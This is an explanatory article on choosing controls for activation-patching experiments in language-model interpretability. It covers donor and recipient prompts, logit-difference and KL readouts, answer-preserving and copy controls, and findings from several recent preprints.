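# Choosing controls for activation-patching experiments: answer-preserving controls, copy controls and selectivity ratios

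## What a patching experiment measures and why it needs a control

Activation patching is a way to study how a neural network, usually a language model, produces its output. A researcher runs the model on one prompt, stores part of its internal state, inserts that part into a run on a different prompt, and records how the output changes. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to explain models by their internal workings, use it to find where a model holds a piece of information and whether later computation depends on it. The technique is also called causal tracing, interchange intervention, resample ablation and causal mediation analysis.

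A changed output shows that the inserted state matters, but not why. Suppose a model is solving (3+4)+2, and a researcher claims that a certain internal vector holds the inner sum, 7. If the researcher replaces that vector with one from a different problem, the answer may change because the inserted vector holds that problem's inner sum. But it may also change because the inserted vector holds that problem's final answer, or one of the answer's digits, or because any foreign vector would disrupt the computation at that point. A control is an additional patch or measurement for which these explanations predict different results. Names for controls vary between papers, so readers need to know which prompt supplied the state and what the researcher measured.

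### Tokens, layers and logits

A transformer, the kind of network behind current language models, first splits its prompt into tokens, the units of text it processes. "(3+4)+2=" might become eight tokens, one per character. Each token becomes a vector, a long list of numbers, which a stack of layers then refines. *PatchLens* (2026), a preprint that explains interpretability tools to non-experts, defines an activation as the vector at a given layer and token position. The activations at one position, from the first layer to the last, form the residual stream at that position. Each layer has an attention part, which brings in information from other positions, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which transforms the vector at each position separately. The attention part consists of several heads that work in parallel. A researcher can patch the output of one head, the output of one MLP, or the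 entire residual stream at one layer and position.

At the last position, the unembedding converts the last layer's vector into one score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function converts the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. The probabilities depend only on the differences between logits, so adding 1 to every logit leaves them unchanged. After "(3+4)+2=", a model that adds correctly gives its highest logit to "9".

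### The donor, the recipient and the patched run

The recipient is the prompt whose run the patch alters. In the example used from here on, the recipient is (3+4)+2=9. The donor is the prompt whose run supplies the inserted activation. The candidate variable is the internal value that this activation supposedly carries, here the inner sum, 7. An experiment takes three runs:

1. Run the model on the donor and store the activations of interest.
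2. Run the model on the recipient and record the output.
3. Run the model on the recipient again, overwrite one chosen activation with the stored one, let the remaining layers proceed as usual, and record the output.

The researcher compares the third run with the second and usually repeats the procedure for many layers, positions or heads. The donor and recipient should have the same number of tokens, so that each position in one corresponds to a position in the other.

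The arithmetic example is based on one in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021). They imagine a network that adds three numbers x, y and z. To test the hypothesis that a location L₁ holds x+y, they take the activation at L₁ from a run on (4, 5, 6) and insert it into a run on (1, 2, 3). If L₁ holds x+y and the rest of the network uses it, the output should be 4+5+3=12. Without the patch, the network outputs 15 for (4, 5, 6) and 6 for (1, 2, 3), so neither run would produce 12. Geiger and colleagues require the match to hold for all pairs of inputs before they conclude that L₁ plays the role of x+y.

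Experiments are needed to tell whether a real language model forms such an inner sum. *Interpreting the Latent Structure of Operator Precedence in Language Models* (2025) reports that intermediate results of three-operand expressions are readable in LLaMA 3.2-3B, most clearly in its deeper layers. *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2025) describes a more gradual picture in a GPT-2 small model trained to add three numbers. Between layers 5 and 11, hypotheses in which the network has summed two of the three numbers reach only intermediate accuracy under patching. The 7 in the running example is therefore a hypothesis about the model that the experiment is supposed to test.

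Only patches between layers can provide evidence about an inner sum, because the transformer's architecture fixes the result of a patch at either end of the stack. The last position holds "=" in every prompt of this form, so before the first layer its vector is the same in donor and recipient, and patching it has no effect. After the last layer, that vector completely determines the logits, so patching it reproduces the donor's output exactly, whatever the model computed in earlier layers.

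### Two papers behind current practice

By 2023 patching was in wide use, but each group did it differently. In *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, Zhang and Nanda (2023) made what they believed to be the first systematic comparison of these variants. They distinguish a clean run, a corrupted run and a patched run. In their example, the clean prompt is "The Eiffel Tower is in" (Paris) and the corrupted prompt is "The Colosseum is in" (Rome). The patched run repeats the corrupted run with one activation restored from the clean run, so the clean prompt is the donor and the corrupted prompt is the recipient. If the model answers "Paris" again, the patched component is important for producing that answer.

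"Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models" compares two ways of making the corrupted prompt. The first, introduced by Meng and colleagues in 2022, adds strong random noise to the vectors of the key tokens. The second swaps those tokens for similar ones, as in the Colosseum example. On 145 pairs of factual prompts in GPT-2 XL, noise produced a clear peak in patching effects around layer 16. That peak was two to five times as high as the largest effect under token replacement, which showed hardly any peak.

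A second task suggests why. The model has to complete a sentence such as "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to" with "Mary". Certain attention heads in GPT-2 small copy the name they attend to, and on clean prompts they put 0.58 of their attention on the correct name. Noise split their attention between the two names, at 0.26 and 0.21, while token replacement kept the attention pattern but swapped the names. Restoring a group of earlier heads that influence which name is copied recovered the full effect under token replacement (1.04, where 1 is complete) and about half of it under noise (0.49). Zhang and Nanda tentatively infer that noise puts the model into states that never occurred in training and breaks the mechanism under study. They recommend token replacement wherever the prompts allow it. The arithmetic example follows this recommendation by using only ordinary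 sums as donors.

They also warn about patching several adjacent layers at once. In most of their settings, the peak effect of the joint patch was at least 20% higher than the sum of the single-layer effects, so the result can be attributed only to the group of layers as a whole.

In *How to use and interpret activation patching*, a guide based on their experience, Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) stress that a patch traces only the difference between the two prompts. With "Angela Merkel is the leader of" and "Joe Biden is the leader of", patching finds components that handle the leader's identity. It misses components that register that the subject is a political leader, or that prepare for a country as the answer, because these behave alike in both runs. *When Models Decide and When They Bind* (2026) makes the stronger claim that the altered prompt "essentially defines the task". In the arithmetic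 example, the choice of donor therefore determines which hypotheses the experiment can distinguish.

The result of a patch can also depend on its direction. Moving a clean activation into a corrupted run, which Heimersheim and Nanda call denoising, tests whether the activation is enough to restore a behaviour. Moving a corrupted activation into a clean run, or noising, tests whether the behaviour needs the original activation. If a component C fires only when both A and B are intact, denoising A alone does nothing, because B is still corrupted, while noising A alone breaks the output. If either A or B is enough for C to fire, denoising A alone restores the output, while noising A alone does nothing. When both prompts are ordinary sums, neither is corrupted, and a single patch both removes the recipient's 7 and supplies the donor's value.

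The guide also warns that the activation patched into a late component was computed from clean versions of everything before it. Patching it in can therefore restore the answer even if earlier components computed the value, so success at a late layer is weak evidence of where, or in what form, the model computed it.

### Readouts

A readout is the number a researcher takes from the output. The commonest is the logit difference between two answers r and r′:

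$$\mathrm{LD}(r,r') = \mathrm{Logit}(r) - \mathrm{Logit}(r')$$

Usually r is the answer of the clean prompt and r′ that of the corrupted one. Raw logit differences vary in scale from prompt to prompt, so many studies report a normalised recovery:

$$R = \frac{\mathrm{LD}_{\text{patched}} - \mathrm{LD}_{\text{corrupted}}}{\mathrm{LD}_{\text{clean}} - \mathrm{LD}_{\text{corrupted}}}$$

R is 0 when the patch leaves the logit difference unchanged and 1 when the patch moves it to the donor's value. For example, suppose the donor is (2+3)+2=7, with r=7 and r′=9, and the logit difference is −6 in the recipient run and +6 in the donor run. A patched value of +3 then gives R = (3+6)/(6+6) = 0.75.

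The answer-change rate is cruder. Over n pairs of prompts it is the share in which the model's top answer after the patch, â, differs from its top answer before:

$$\text{answer-change rate} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}\!\left[\hat a_i^{\text{patched}} \neq \hat a_i^{\text{recipient}}\right]$$

In the case above, a patched logit difference of −1 would give R = 0.42 and no change of answer at all.

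Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence compares whole probability distributions instead of two chosen answers. For distributions P and Q over the vocabulary, and the patching effect built from them, the formulas are:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P\,\|\,Q) = \sum_v P(v)\log\frac{P(v)}{Q(v)}$$

$$\text{effect} = D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P_{\text{clean}}\,\|\,P_{\text{corrupted}}) - D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P_{\text{clean}}\,\|\,P_{\text{patched}})$$

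The effect is positive when the patch brings the recipient's output closer to the donor's. It reflects changes in any token, including many unrelated to the task.

Some studies measure a patch's effect by the change in the probability of the correct answer. Zhang and Nanda advise against this because it can miss negative effects. In their name-completion task, the correct name had an average probability of 0.03 in the corrupted run. A probability can't fall below zero, so the largest possible negative effect was −0.03, while their detection threshold, two standard deviations below the mean, was about −0.027. One head known to hurt performance scored −0.022, so it was missed using probability but detected using the logit difference. Probability also exaggerates effects near a threshold. Heimersheim and Nanda note that adding 2 to a logit can raise a probability by 1 percentage point or by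 40, depending on where it started. Log-probability works better but flattens out once the answer is the model's first choice.

Both papers prefer the logit difference, and the 2024 guide describes its main weakness. The difference can rise because the wanted answer's logit rose or because the other answer's logit fell, and a patch that merely damages the model tends to lower the logit of whichever answer was on top. With the numbers above, a patch that wipes out all preference between 7 and 9 brings the logit difference to 0, so R is (0+6)/12 = 0.5. The patch would count as half recovery even though the model no longer prefers either answer. Heimersheim and Nanda advise checking the two logits separately and computing several readouts side by side.

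An answer-change rate can have the same fault. *Test, then Route* (Thavarasa and Sukumar, 2026), a preprint on how models follow if-then rules, guards against it by counting a changed answer only if the two permitted answers together still hold at least 0.30 of the probability. With this threshold, random vectors of matched size changed the answer in only about 2% of cases.

### What else can move the output

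A patch can change the model's output because it carries the donor's answer. This is the most likely explanation in late layers, where the model has nearly finished computing its answer. The preprint *Gathered, Not Admitted* (2026) describes patches from layer 51 onward that made the model output the donor's symbol without transferring the hidden variable under study. It also reports that in 8 of 60 prompt pairs, the symbol the hypothesis predicted was also the donor's own answer, so producing that symbol could not count as evidence for the hypothesis.

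A copied input is harder to notice. The activation at the last position may hold traces of the donor's digits, which later layers use to compute something new. Merin (2026), in the preprint *Copied, Mixed or Computed?*, found that every token he varied left a trace at that position, even a colour word in an irrelevant sentence. The donor and recipient vectors may therefore differ only in traces of the prompts' tokens, without encoding a sum.

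A patch can also transfer broad prompt context, such as the format, the type of task and the range of plausible answers. In *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable*, a preprint on attention heads, Quirke (2026) patched a head's activation from a prompt that adds clock times into one that subtracts them, which raised the log-probability of the addition answer by 1.209. A control donor that left the requested computation unchanged raised it by 1.338, so the first increase alone does not show that the patch transferred "addition". *Language Defaults Before Content* (2026), a preprint on multilingual models, describes the same ambiguity, in which a gain may come from the donor's content or from a content-free signal about how to carry out the task.

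Finally, a patch disturbs the run because the inserted vector fits the donor's surrounding activations, not the recipient's. This mismatch alone can make the recipient's original answer less likely. It doesn't make any particular new answer likely, but it can affect every readout listed above.

The usual baseline, the unpatched recipient, cannot rule out any of these causes, because all of them begin with the patch. The preprint *Auditing CoT Answer-Hijack Patches* (2026) tested patches on a set of 30 puzzle prompts. Inserting the activation from the matching clean run recovered the answer in 60% of cases, and inserting one from a clean run on a different problem still recovered it in 43%. Because most of the effect remained with the mismatched donor, comparing the 60% only with the unpatched model would overstate the evidence that the activation carried the solution to that puzzle. The 17-point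 gap is itself uncertain with samples this small, and the preprint does not treat the two kinds of donor as equivalent.

### Four donors for one recipient

The table shows the answer that each explanation predicts in the arithmetic example for four donors. The recipient is always (3+4)+2=9. "Inner sum used" means that the later layers add the donor's inner sum to the recipient's 2. "Inner sum written out" means that the model outputs the inserted value as its answer.

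| Donor | Inner sum used | Donor's answer copied | Inner sum written out | No effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2+3)+1=6 | 5+2 = **7** | **6** | **5** | **9** |
| (5+2)+1=8 | 7+2 = **9** | **8** | **7** | **9** |
| (1+4)+4=9 | 5+2 = **7** | **9** | **5** | **9** |
| (2+3)+2=7 | 5+2 = **7** | **7** | **5** | **9** |

The donor (2+3)+1 is the most informative because its four predicted outputs all differ. An output of 7 supports the claim that the model used the inner sum. An output of 6 suggests a copied answer, 5 suggests an inner sum that went straight to the output, and 9 suggests that the patch had no effect. The model should output 8 if the patch replaces exactly one of the recipient's three digits with the donor's, since (2+4)+2, (3+3)+2 and (3+4)+1 all equal 8.

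This donor does not rule out one alternative explanation. If the patch carries both inner digits, 2 and 3, and the later layers add them, the output is again 7. No choice of final answer can distinguish a stored sum from stored digits that are added later. This calls for a copy control, a condition that measures how much of an effect could come from carrying an input or an answer over unchanged.

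The donor (5+2)+1 has the same inner sum as the recipient, 7, but its answer is 8 instead of 9. If the patched activation carries the inner sum and nothing else that affects the answer, the recipient's answer should stay at 9. A change to 8 would suggest that the patch carried over the donor's answer. Patching an irrelevant place would also leave the answer at 9, so an unchanged answer means little unless patching in another donor's activation at the same place does change it.

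The donor (1+4)+4 has the same answer as the recipient, so copying that answer would leave the output at 9, while using the donor's inner sum would change it to 7. A researcher who expected no change because the answers match would misread a 7 as a failed control, when it is the result the inner-sum hypothesis predicts. Papers use similar names for this kind of donor and for the kind that shares the recipient's inner sum, such as (5+2)+1, although the hypothesis predicts no change for the second kind. *Which Differences Matter?* (2026), a preprint on decision tasks, labels its versions separately, as same-rule and same-answer donors.

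The donor (2+3)+2 is the one that cannot separate using the inner sum from copying the donor's answer, though it is the natural choice for a minimal change because only its inner digits differ from the recipient's. The outer number is 2 in both prompts, so the donor's own answer is exactly what the recipient should give after receiving the donor's inner sum. A recovery of R = 1 therefore fits both accounts equally well.

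The readout has to match the donor. An answer-change rate counts 5, 6, 7 and 8 all as changes, so it loses the distinction that (2+3)+1 provides. A logit difference between 7 and 9 can also mislead. Suppose the recipient run gives 9 a logit of 12 and 7 a logit of 4, a difference of −8, and a patch carrying the donor's answer leaves 6 at 12, 7 at 5 and 9 at 4. The difference rises to +1, which looks like strong support for the inner sum, but the model answers 6. Normalised recovery has a further problem with this donor. With r=6, it measures movement towards the donor's answer, which is what the copying account predicts. With r=7, the denominator depends on how the donor run scores 7 against 9, both wrong answers to (2+3)+1, so R = 1 no longer marks a complete transfer.

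For (2+3)+1, it is better to record the logit of every digit in the table's row and the share of pairs that produce each digit, for both the patch of interest and the control patches. A selectivity ratio divides the effect of the patch of interest by the effect of a control patch, so it uses only the sizes of the two effects and omits which digits the patches produced.

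## Answer-preserving controls: two designs with opposite predictions

An answer-preserving control is a patch whose donor keeps something about the answer fixed, and two designs fit this description. A same-variable donor has the same value of the candidate variable as the recipient, but in a different context, so a patch that carries only that variable should leave the recipient's answer unchanged. An equal-answer donor has the same final answer as the recipient but a different value of the variable, so a patch that carries only the variable should change the answer.

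### Building a same-variable donor

The idea predates the recent preprints. Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing*, a method for testing explanations of neural networks, treats an explanation as a claim about which activations a researcher can swap without affecting behaviour. If a component is thought to detect whether the input is even, the researcher replaces its activation with one from a different even input and expects the same output, as *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) explains. In the theory of *Causal Abstraction* (2023), these swaps are interchange interventions in which a variable of the hypothesised algorithm has the same value for the donor and recipient inputs.

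*Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (2023) gives an example from outside language, a network that finds its way to a piece of cheese. Eleven of its channels seemed to track where the cheese was. Replacing the activations in these channels with activations from another maze barely changed the network's behaviour if the cheese was in the same place in both mazes, but changed it significantly if the cheese was elsewhere.

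For the recipient (3+4)+2=9, the steps are:

1. Write down the value that the hypothesis gives the candidate variable, here an inner sum of 7.
2. Choose a donor with that value and a different final answer, such as (5+2)+1=8. The donor (4+3)+2 also has an inner sum of 7, but its answer is 9, so a copied answer would go unnoticed.
3. Keep the format and the number of tokens the same, and drop pairs in which the model gets either prompt wrong.
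4. Patch at the place and layer used in the main experiment, and patch a donor with another inner sum, such as (2+3)+1, at the same place.

If the answer stays at 9 with the first donor and moves to 7 with the second, this fits the claim that the activation carries the inner sum. If the first donor moves the answer to 8, the activation carries more than the inner sum. The extra information could be the donor's answer or its outer number, because (3+4)+1 is also 8. Changes to arbitrary answers suggest that the patch merely disturbed the run.

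The surroundings should differ as much as the format allows. For example, the donor (6+1)+1 shares no digit with the recipient. If such a donor changes the answer, testing donors that differ from the recipient in one respect at a time can help find the cause.

### Building an equal-answer donor

Here the donor must also end in 9, but with an inner sum other than 7. The prediction, computed in advance, is the hybrid answer, which combines the donor's value of the candidate variable with the rest of the recipient's prompt. For the donor (1+4)+4=9 in the table of four donors above, the hybrid answer is 5+2=7.

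The hybrid answer has to differ from the recipient's answer. For addition problems, it always does when the inner sums differ, but tasks with few possible answers need checking. If the question were whether the total exceeds 5, inner sums of 7 and 5 would both give "yes" with an outer number of 2, and the patch could work without changing the answer.

The hybrid answer should also differ from what rival explanations predict, which makes (1+4)+4 a poor choice of donor. It has a 4 in the same place as the recipient, so a patch that carried only the donor's first digit would produce (1+4)+2=7, the same as the hybrid answer. The donor (2+3)+4=9 avoids this because its inner sum is also 5, but replacing just one of the recipient's inner digits gives 8. The choice of donor can decide the result. In the preprint *Does the Workspace Do the Work?* (2026), a donor whose own answer equalled the hybrid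 answer gave 512 successes out of 512 in two models. A donor that made the possible answers distinct produced one answer in all 512 cases in one model and a different answer in all 512 in the other.

The next table lists what each output suggests for the recipient (3+4)+2=9.

| Output after the patch | Same-variable donor (5+2)+1=8 | Equal-answer donor (2+3)+4=9 |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | Inner sum carried, or nothing carried | Answer carried, or nothing carried |
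| 8 | Donor's answer or outer number carried | One inner digit carried |
| 7 | Inner sum written out, or second inner digit carried | Inner sum carried and used |
| 5 | No specific explanation; probably disturbance | Inner sum written out |

An inert patch passes the same-variable test but fails the equal-answer test, so the two designs work best together. A patch that carries only the donor's answer fails both tests, but one that carries both inner digits for later layers to add passes both, so neither design replaces a copy control.

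### When equal answers fix the readout at zero

An equal-answer donor breaks the most common readout, the logit difference between the donor's answer and the recipient's. When both answers are 9, this becomes

$$\mathrm{LD}(9,9) = \mathrm{Logit}(9) - \mathrm{Logit}(9) = 0$$

in the recipient run, the donor run and the patched run alike. The patch could switch the model's answer to 7 or reduce its output to noise, and the readout would still be zero. A paper that reports "no effect" from such a control has reported an identity of algebra.

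Normalised recovery, which Thavarasa and Sukumar use, makes the problem worse because with LD(9,9) it becomes 0/0, which is undefined. Software may return an error, or it may return an ordinary-looking 0 if a small constant is added to the denominator.

Choosing two fixed answers, such as 9 and 7, removes the identity, but the denominator can still be close to zero because both runs favour 9, perhaps by similar margins. Suppose 9 leads 7 by 8.0 in the recipient run and by 8.2 in the donor run, and the patch cuts the lead to 3.0. Recovery is then (3.0−8.0)/(8.2−8.0) = −25, which mostly reflects the small gap between the unpatched runs.

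The same problem arises with a same-variable donor that happens to share the recipient's answer, as in (5+2)+2=9. This will happen often in yes-or-no tasks.

Four other readouts remain usable, because each compares the patched run with the unpatched recipient and doesn't need the donor's answer to be different:

- **The drop in the recipient answer's log-probability**, log p(9) before the patch minus log p(9) after it.
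- **The margin over a fixed wrong answer**, Logit(9) − Logit(7), with the wrong answer chosen before the experiment. The hybrid answer is the natural choice.
- **The answer-change rate**, together with a count of which answers appeared.
- **The KL divergence** between the recipient's output distribution and the patched one, $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P_{\text{recipient}}\,\|\,P_{\text{patched}})$.

In an invented example, only the tokens 9, 7 and 5 have noticeable probability, and their logits in the recipient run are 6, 0 and 0.

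| Effect of the patch | Logits of 9, 7, 5 | LD(9,9) | Drop in log p(9) | Margin of 9 over 7 | Top answer | KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6, 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 6 | 9 | 0 |
| Disturbance | 1, 0, 0 | 0 | 0.55 | 1 | 9 | 0.52 |
| Inner sum used | 0, 6, 0 | 0 | 6.00 | −6 | 7 | 5.96 |

The forced-zero column is the same for a perfect transfer as for no effect. The disturbance shows up in the other three readouts but not in the answer-change rate. None of those three is enough alone, because the log-probability and the KL divergence don't show which answer gained, and the margin wouldn't show a switch from 9 to 5 if 9 still led 7 by 6. The drop in log p(9) and the top answer are together enough in most cases.

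### Attention heads that seem to hold an operation

Quirke applied both kinds of control to attention heads in three instruction-tuned models with 7 to 8 billion parameters (Qwen2.5, Llama 3 and Mistral). The prompts asked for arithmetic, comparisons, properties of digits, dates or clock times. The candidate variable was the operation a prompt requests, such as finding the largest number instead of the smallest.

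Quirke first looked for heads whose removal hurt one type of prompt more than the others, then checked whether a simple classifier could identify the operation from them and whether restoring a head's own activation repaired the damage. Finally, Quirke moved activations between prompts that request opposite operations. To count as a transfer of the operation, a patch had to change the ranking of the answers and outperform four controls: a same-computation donor, a same-answer donor, a self-patch and a random change of matched size.

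Clock-time prompts in Qwen looked like a favourable case. Removing the five selected heads lowered the correct answer's log-probability by 1.875 nats (natural-log units) on these prompts, and by at most 0.486 nats on other types of prompt. Restoring the leading head's activation over the prompt repaired 82% of the damage. This is the head described earlier, whose activation raised the addition answer's log-probability by 1.209 nats in a time-subtraction prompt, compared with 1.338 nats for the same-computation control. These gains multiply the answer's probability by about 3.4 and 3.8, respectively.

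The same-computation control uses a same-variable donor, which requests the same operation as the recipient, so patching a head that carried only the operation should have had no effect. The control also cut the share of prompts where the correct answer ranked first from 0.625 to 0.500. Impossible answers and distractors with the right format rose along with the donor's answer. Quirke concludes that the head moved broad prompt context. The preprint gives only point estimates for these transfers, so the control's slightly larger transfer is weak evidence of a real difference, but Quirke's conclusion requires only that it was not clearly smaller.

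Patching most other heads had too little effect for a control to be useful. Patching one Llama head changed the donor answer's log-probability by 0.001 nats on digit prompts, and patching another lowered it by 0.21 nats on comparison prompts. On Mistral's comparison prompts, patching did change the scores, but the controls changed them about as much.

A separate test on one Qwen head also used the same-answer control. A few directions in the head's activation seemed to carry the relation that a comparison asks for, such as "largest". Injecting them at a later layer raised the donor answer's log-probability by 0.222 nats but changed no answers on ten prompts where the model was close to undecided. Same-answer controls could produce similar shifts, which Quirke takes as a sign that the effect is not specific to the operation.

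Whether similar movement points to copying depends on whose answer the control preserves. In the preprint's glossary, the donor and recipient share an answer but require different operations. A patch that carries the operation should still move the output with such a donor, so similar movement isn't evidence against operation transfer. The appendix describes replacing the original donor with a prompt that has the same answer but a different operation, and "the same answer" could also mean the original donor's answer. In that version, similar movement does point to copying. For example, suppose the original donor is (2+3)+1=6, the replacement is (1+2)+3=6, and the recipient adds 2 to its inner sum. A copied answer gives 6 with both donors, while a transferred inner sum gives 7 with the first and 5 with the second.

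The same ambiguity affects controls that keep a rule fixed. *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (2026), a preprint on how models infer rules from examples, uses a control donor that shares the original donor's rule but none of its sampled tokens. This control tests whether the effect depends on those particular tokens. If the patch carries the abstract rule, the effect should persist. "Same rule" and "same answer" are therefore ambiguous unless the paper says whether the control matches the recipient or the original donor.

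Quirke's negative result is limited in scope because the full set of controls covers roughly 8 of the 15 combinations of model and prompt type, and it tests only attention heads. The operation could happen in an MLP, in the residual stream or across a group of heads.

The other limit is sensitivity. Quirke added a known task vector to Qwen prompts that left the task open, and success rose from 0.267 to 0.800, which shows that a similar kind of intervention can work. But the same vector had no effect when the prompt explicitly requested the opposite task, as the prompts in the head transfers did. In a small transformer trained on addition and subtraction, an intervention could override the prompt in one of three training runs, raising success from 0.04 to 0.94. The other two runs never formed a strong enough signal to test. Quirke acknowledges that neither check shows that the method would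 detect an operation carried by attention heads in a real model.

### Varying one input at a time

Darade and Thorat (2026), in *Represented Is Not Computed*, a preprint, obtained a much cleaner result from transformers that they trained on a single task. The input is a number N, a base B and a digit position D, and the output is the digit at position D when N is written in base B:

$$y = \left\lfloor \frac{N}{B^D} \right\rfloor \bmod B$$

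For N=255, B=16 and D=1, the quotient is 15.9. Rounding down gives 15, which is also the answer. Three networks with different random seeds averaged 99.83% on combinations of N and B that were absent from training.

The formula suggests that a network might compute the quotient N/B^D first and pass it on. Linear probes, simple models trained to predict a quantity from activations, recovered the quotient at D's position with an R² of 0.96. To test whether the output used it, Darade and Thorat patched the attention route from D's position to the positions that produce the answer. At every layer, the output positions read D's position from the donor run, and everything else stayed as in the recipient run. For each recipient, they chose three donors: one that differed only in N, one only in B and one only in D. Every donor had a different answer from the recipient.

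For the recipient above, a donor with N=100 has a quotient of 6.25, and a donor with B=10 has a quotient of 25.5. If the route carried the quotient, the first donor should change the recipient's answer to 6. With the second donor, reducing 25 by the recipient's base gives 25 mod 16 = 9, which is neither the recipient's original answer nor the donor's answer of 5. If the route carried only D, neither donor should change anything. Both are therefore same-variable donors under the D hypothesis and different-variable donors under the quotient hypothesis.

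Across all three networks, donors that differed only in N or only in B left 100% of answers unchanged. When donors differed only in D, 0% of answers stayed the same and 99.84% matched the donor's answer. This is strong evidence that the route carries D and that the output doesn't take the quotient from that route.

The D-only donors alone could not distinguish transferring D from copying the donor's answer. Because the donor and recipient have the same N and B, both would produce the same output. The N-only and B-only donors rule out copying, because their answers differed from the recipient's and never appeared in the patched output. Several narrow controls can also be more useful than one broad control. A single donor that differed in both N and B would have given the same null result, but a failure would not have shown whether N or B was responsible.

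Darade and Thorat limit their claim to this route. N and B also reach the output by other paths, and the output positions may still do some form of division. The study covers only small networks trained for one task, where the researchers know every relevant input. For a language model solving a word problem, nobody can list every way a same-variable donor should vary.

### A matched entity in a chain of facts

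Two prompts can lead to the same intermediate result by different routes. *When Do Stored Facts Become Available in Looped Transformers?* (Massoli, Padrés Masdemont and colleagues, 2026, preprint) builds such pairs from invented facts. The paper uses a looped transformer, which applies the same block of layers several times. The model receives a starting entity and a series of relations, as in "the employer of the teacher of X", and has to name the entity at the end of the chain. It learned the facts in training and was tested on chains of ten steps.

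Probes showed the intermediate entities appearing in order as the block repeated. At the start of each repetition, the researchers located the furthest entity the model had reached, which they call the frontier, and patched the activation at that point. They replaced the whole vector in one version and, in the other, only the part along directions that distinguish entities, which make up 199 of the vector's 768 dimensions.

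Same-variable donors reached the same frontier entity through different earlier relations. At the second to fifth repetitions, with more than 2,200 pairs each, the recipient kept its original answer in 99.57 to 99.87% of cases when the researchers patched only the entity part, and in 98.33 to 99.52% when they patched the whole vector. Patching the whole vector changed slightly more answers, as one would expect if it carried some traces of the path. At the same repetitions, donors with a different frontier entity produced the answer implied by that entity in 79 to 97% of cases. The patch could therefore change the answer, so an ineffective patch doesn't explain why answers rarely changed when the entities matched.

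The choice of donors alone doesn't distinguish a patch that carries the frontier entity from one that carries only the final answer. The donors shared the recipient's remaining relations, so those that also shared its frontier entity had the same final answer. A patch carrying only the final answer would therefore also have left the output unchanged for these matched donors, and would have produced the donor's answer when the frontier entity differed.

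The timing of the changes fits a model that continues the chain from the inserted entity better than one that outputs an inserted answer. After patches at the first four repetitions, the new answer appeared in at most 0.4% of cases before the fifth repetition and in 77 to 98% at the fifth. The entities immediately after the frontier changed first, within one repetition of the patch. All of these results come from a single trained model, since the three random seeds changed only the test prompts and donors.

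### When nothing moves

Whenever a same-variable control succeeds, a sceptic can object that the patch may have been too weak. It might hit the wrong position, replace too little of the vector, or come after the model has already passed the information on.

The preprint *Which Differences Matter?*, for example, tested whether a 2-billion-parameter language model, with and without fine-tuning, stores the rule it should apply to a set of numbers. In each test pair, the donor and recipient differed in both rule and numbers. A patch counted as successful only if the model gave the answer that the donor's rule produces for the recipient's numbers. Same-rule control donors had the recipient's rule but different numbers, while same-answer control donors had a different rule and different numbers that together gave the recipient's answer.

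The main patch changed 1.56% of predictions in one of the four test settings and none in the other three. So few predictions changed that neither control could distinguish the rule from the answer. Measured by vector length, the patches altered the activation by only 2 to 5%. The models also did poorly on a separate check of the rules they had trained on, where the original model scored 36% and the fine-tuned one 75%, against a required 90%. A null result could therefore mean that the rule was elsewhere, that the patch was too small or that the model often had no correct rule to transfer.

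The best reply to the objection is to show that a donor that does change the answer has an effect when patched at the same place in the same recipients and scored the same way. The D-only and different-entity donors above serve this purpose. Without such a result, a null from a same-variable donor adds almost no evidence for the claim.

Researchers should also decide beforehand how large a control effect still counts as no effect. The preprint *LLMs Know the Constraint But Do Not Use It* (2026) patched activations into scenarios with and without a relevant constraint. Its preregistered rule required a shift of more than 1.0 nat with the constraint and at most 1.0 nat in either direction without it. Fixing the threshold in advance prevents researchers from picking a convenient one after seeing the results, but a treatment effect of 1.1 nats would pass alongside a control effect of 0.9. The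 difference between the two effects, with a confidence interval, is more informative than two separate pass/fail results.

Even a perfect null is only as strong as its sample. If none of n independent pairs changes, the upper end of the exact 95% interval for the true rate of change is

$$1 - 0.025^{1/n}$$

In a further experiment, Quirke tried to switch Qwen between addition and subtraction inside expressions such as (a±b)+c by adding a direction to its residual stream. None of 32 attempts produced the other operation's answer, which puts the upper limit on the success rate at 10.9%. That rules out the 30% effect Quirke had set as a reference, but not a small effect. Bringing the limit below 5% would take 72 pairs with no switches.

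With an equal-answer donor, defenders of the claim can use the sceptic's objection themselves. The claim predicts a new answer, and if none appears, they can blame an insensitive patch. Merin found that patching an intermediate sum between prompts with equal answers gave the predicted result in 0.3% of cases, but noted that an answer already present in the activation could have overridden a weak trace of the sum. Patching earlier, before the answer becomes readable, would test that explanation, provided the sum has formed by then.

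## Copy controls: how much can be explained by carrying a value over

An experiment also needs a copy control, because patching from a same-variable donor or an equal-answer donor can't show whether the model stores the inner sum or stores digits that later layers add. "Copy control" can refer to three different measurements. A self-patch is easily confused with them because it also copies an activation, but it tests only the software. The table applies all four to the recipient (3+4)+2=9.

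| Control | What the researcher measures | What the result bounds | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copied answer | How often the patched run gives the donor's own answer | Effects of a finished answer inside the activation | Count the 6s after a patch from (2+3)+1=6 |
| Copied input | The effect of patching only the part of the activation that encodes an input digit or word | Effects of donor inputs that later layers process again | Patch only the traces of 2 and 3 |
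| Copy-only task | The effect of the same patch when the correct output is the inserted value itself | How reliably the patch delivers a value when no computation remains | Patch into (3+4)+0 and count the 5s |
| Self-patch | The effect of inserting the recipient's own activation | Errors in the patching code | The answer must stay 9 |

These bounds are looser than they look. A copied answer may raise the logit of 6 without making 6 the top answer, so a low count of 6s doesn't prove that the patch carried no answer. The copied-input figure depends on how many of the digit's traces the researcher has found. The copy-only score comes from different prompts, on which the model may work differently. In one test by Merin, a patch changed the answer in 81% of all pairs but in 63% of those where the answer was a plain copy of the inserted value. A copy-only score is therefore not a ceiling on the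 main effect, which matters for studies that divide by it.

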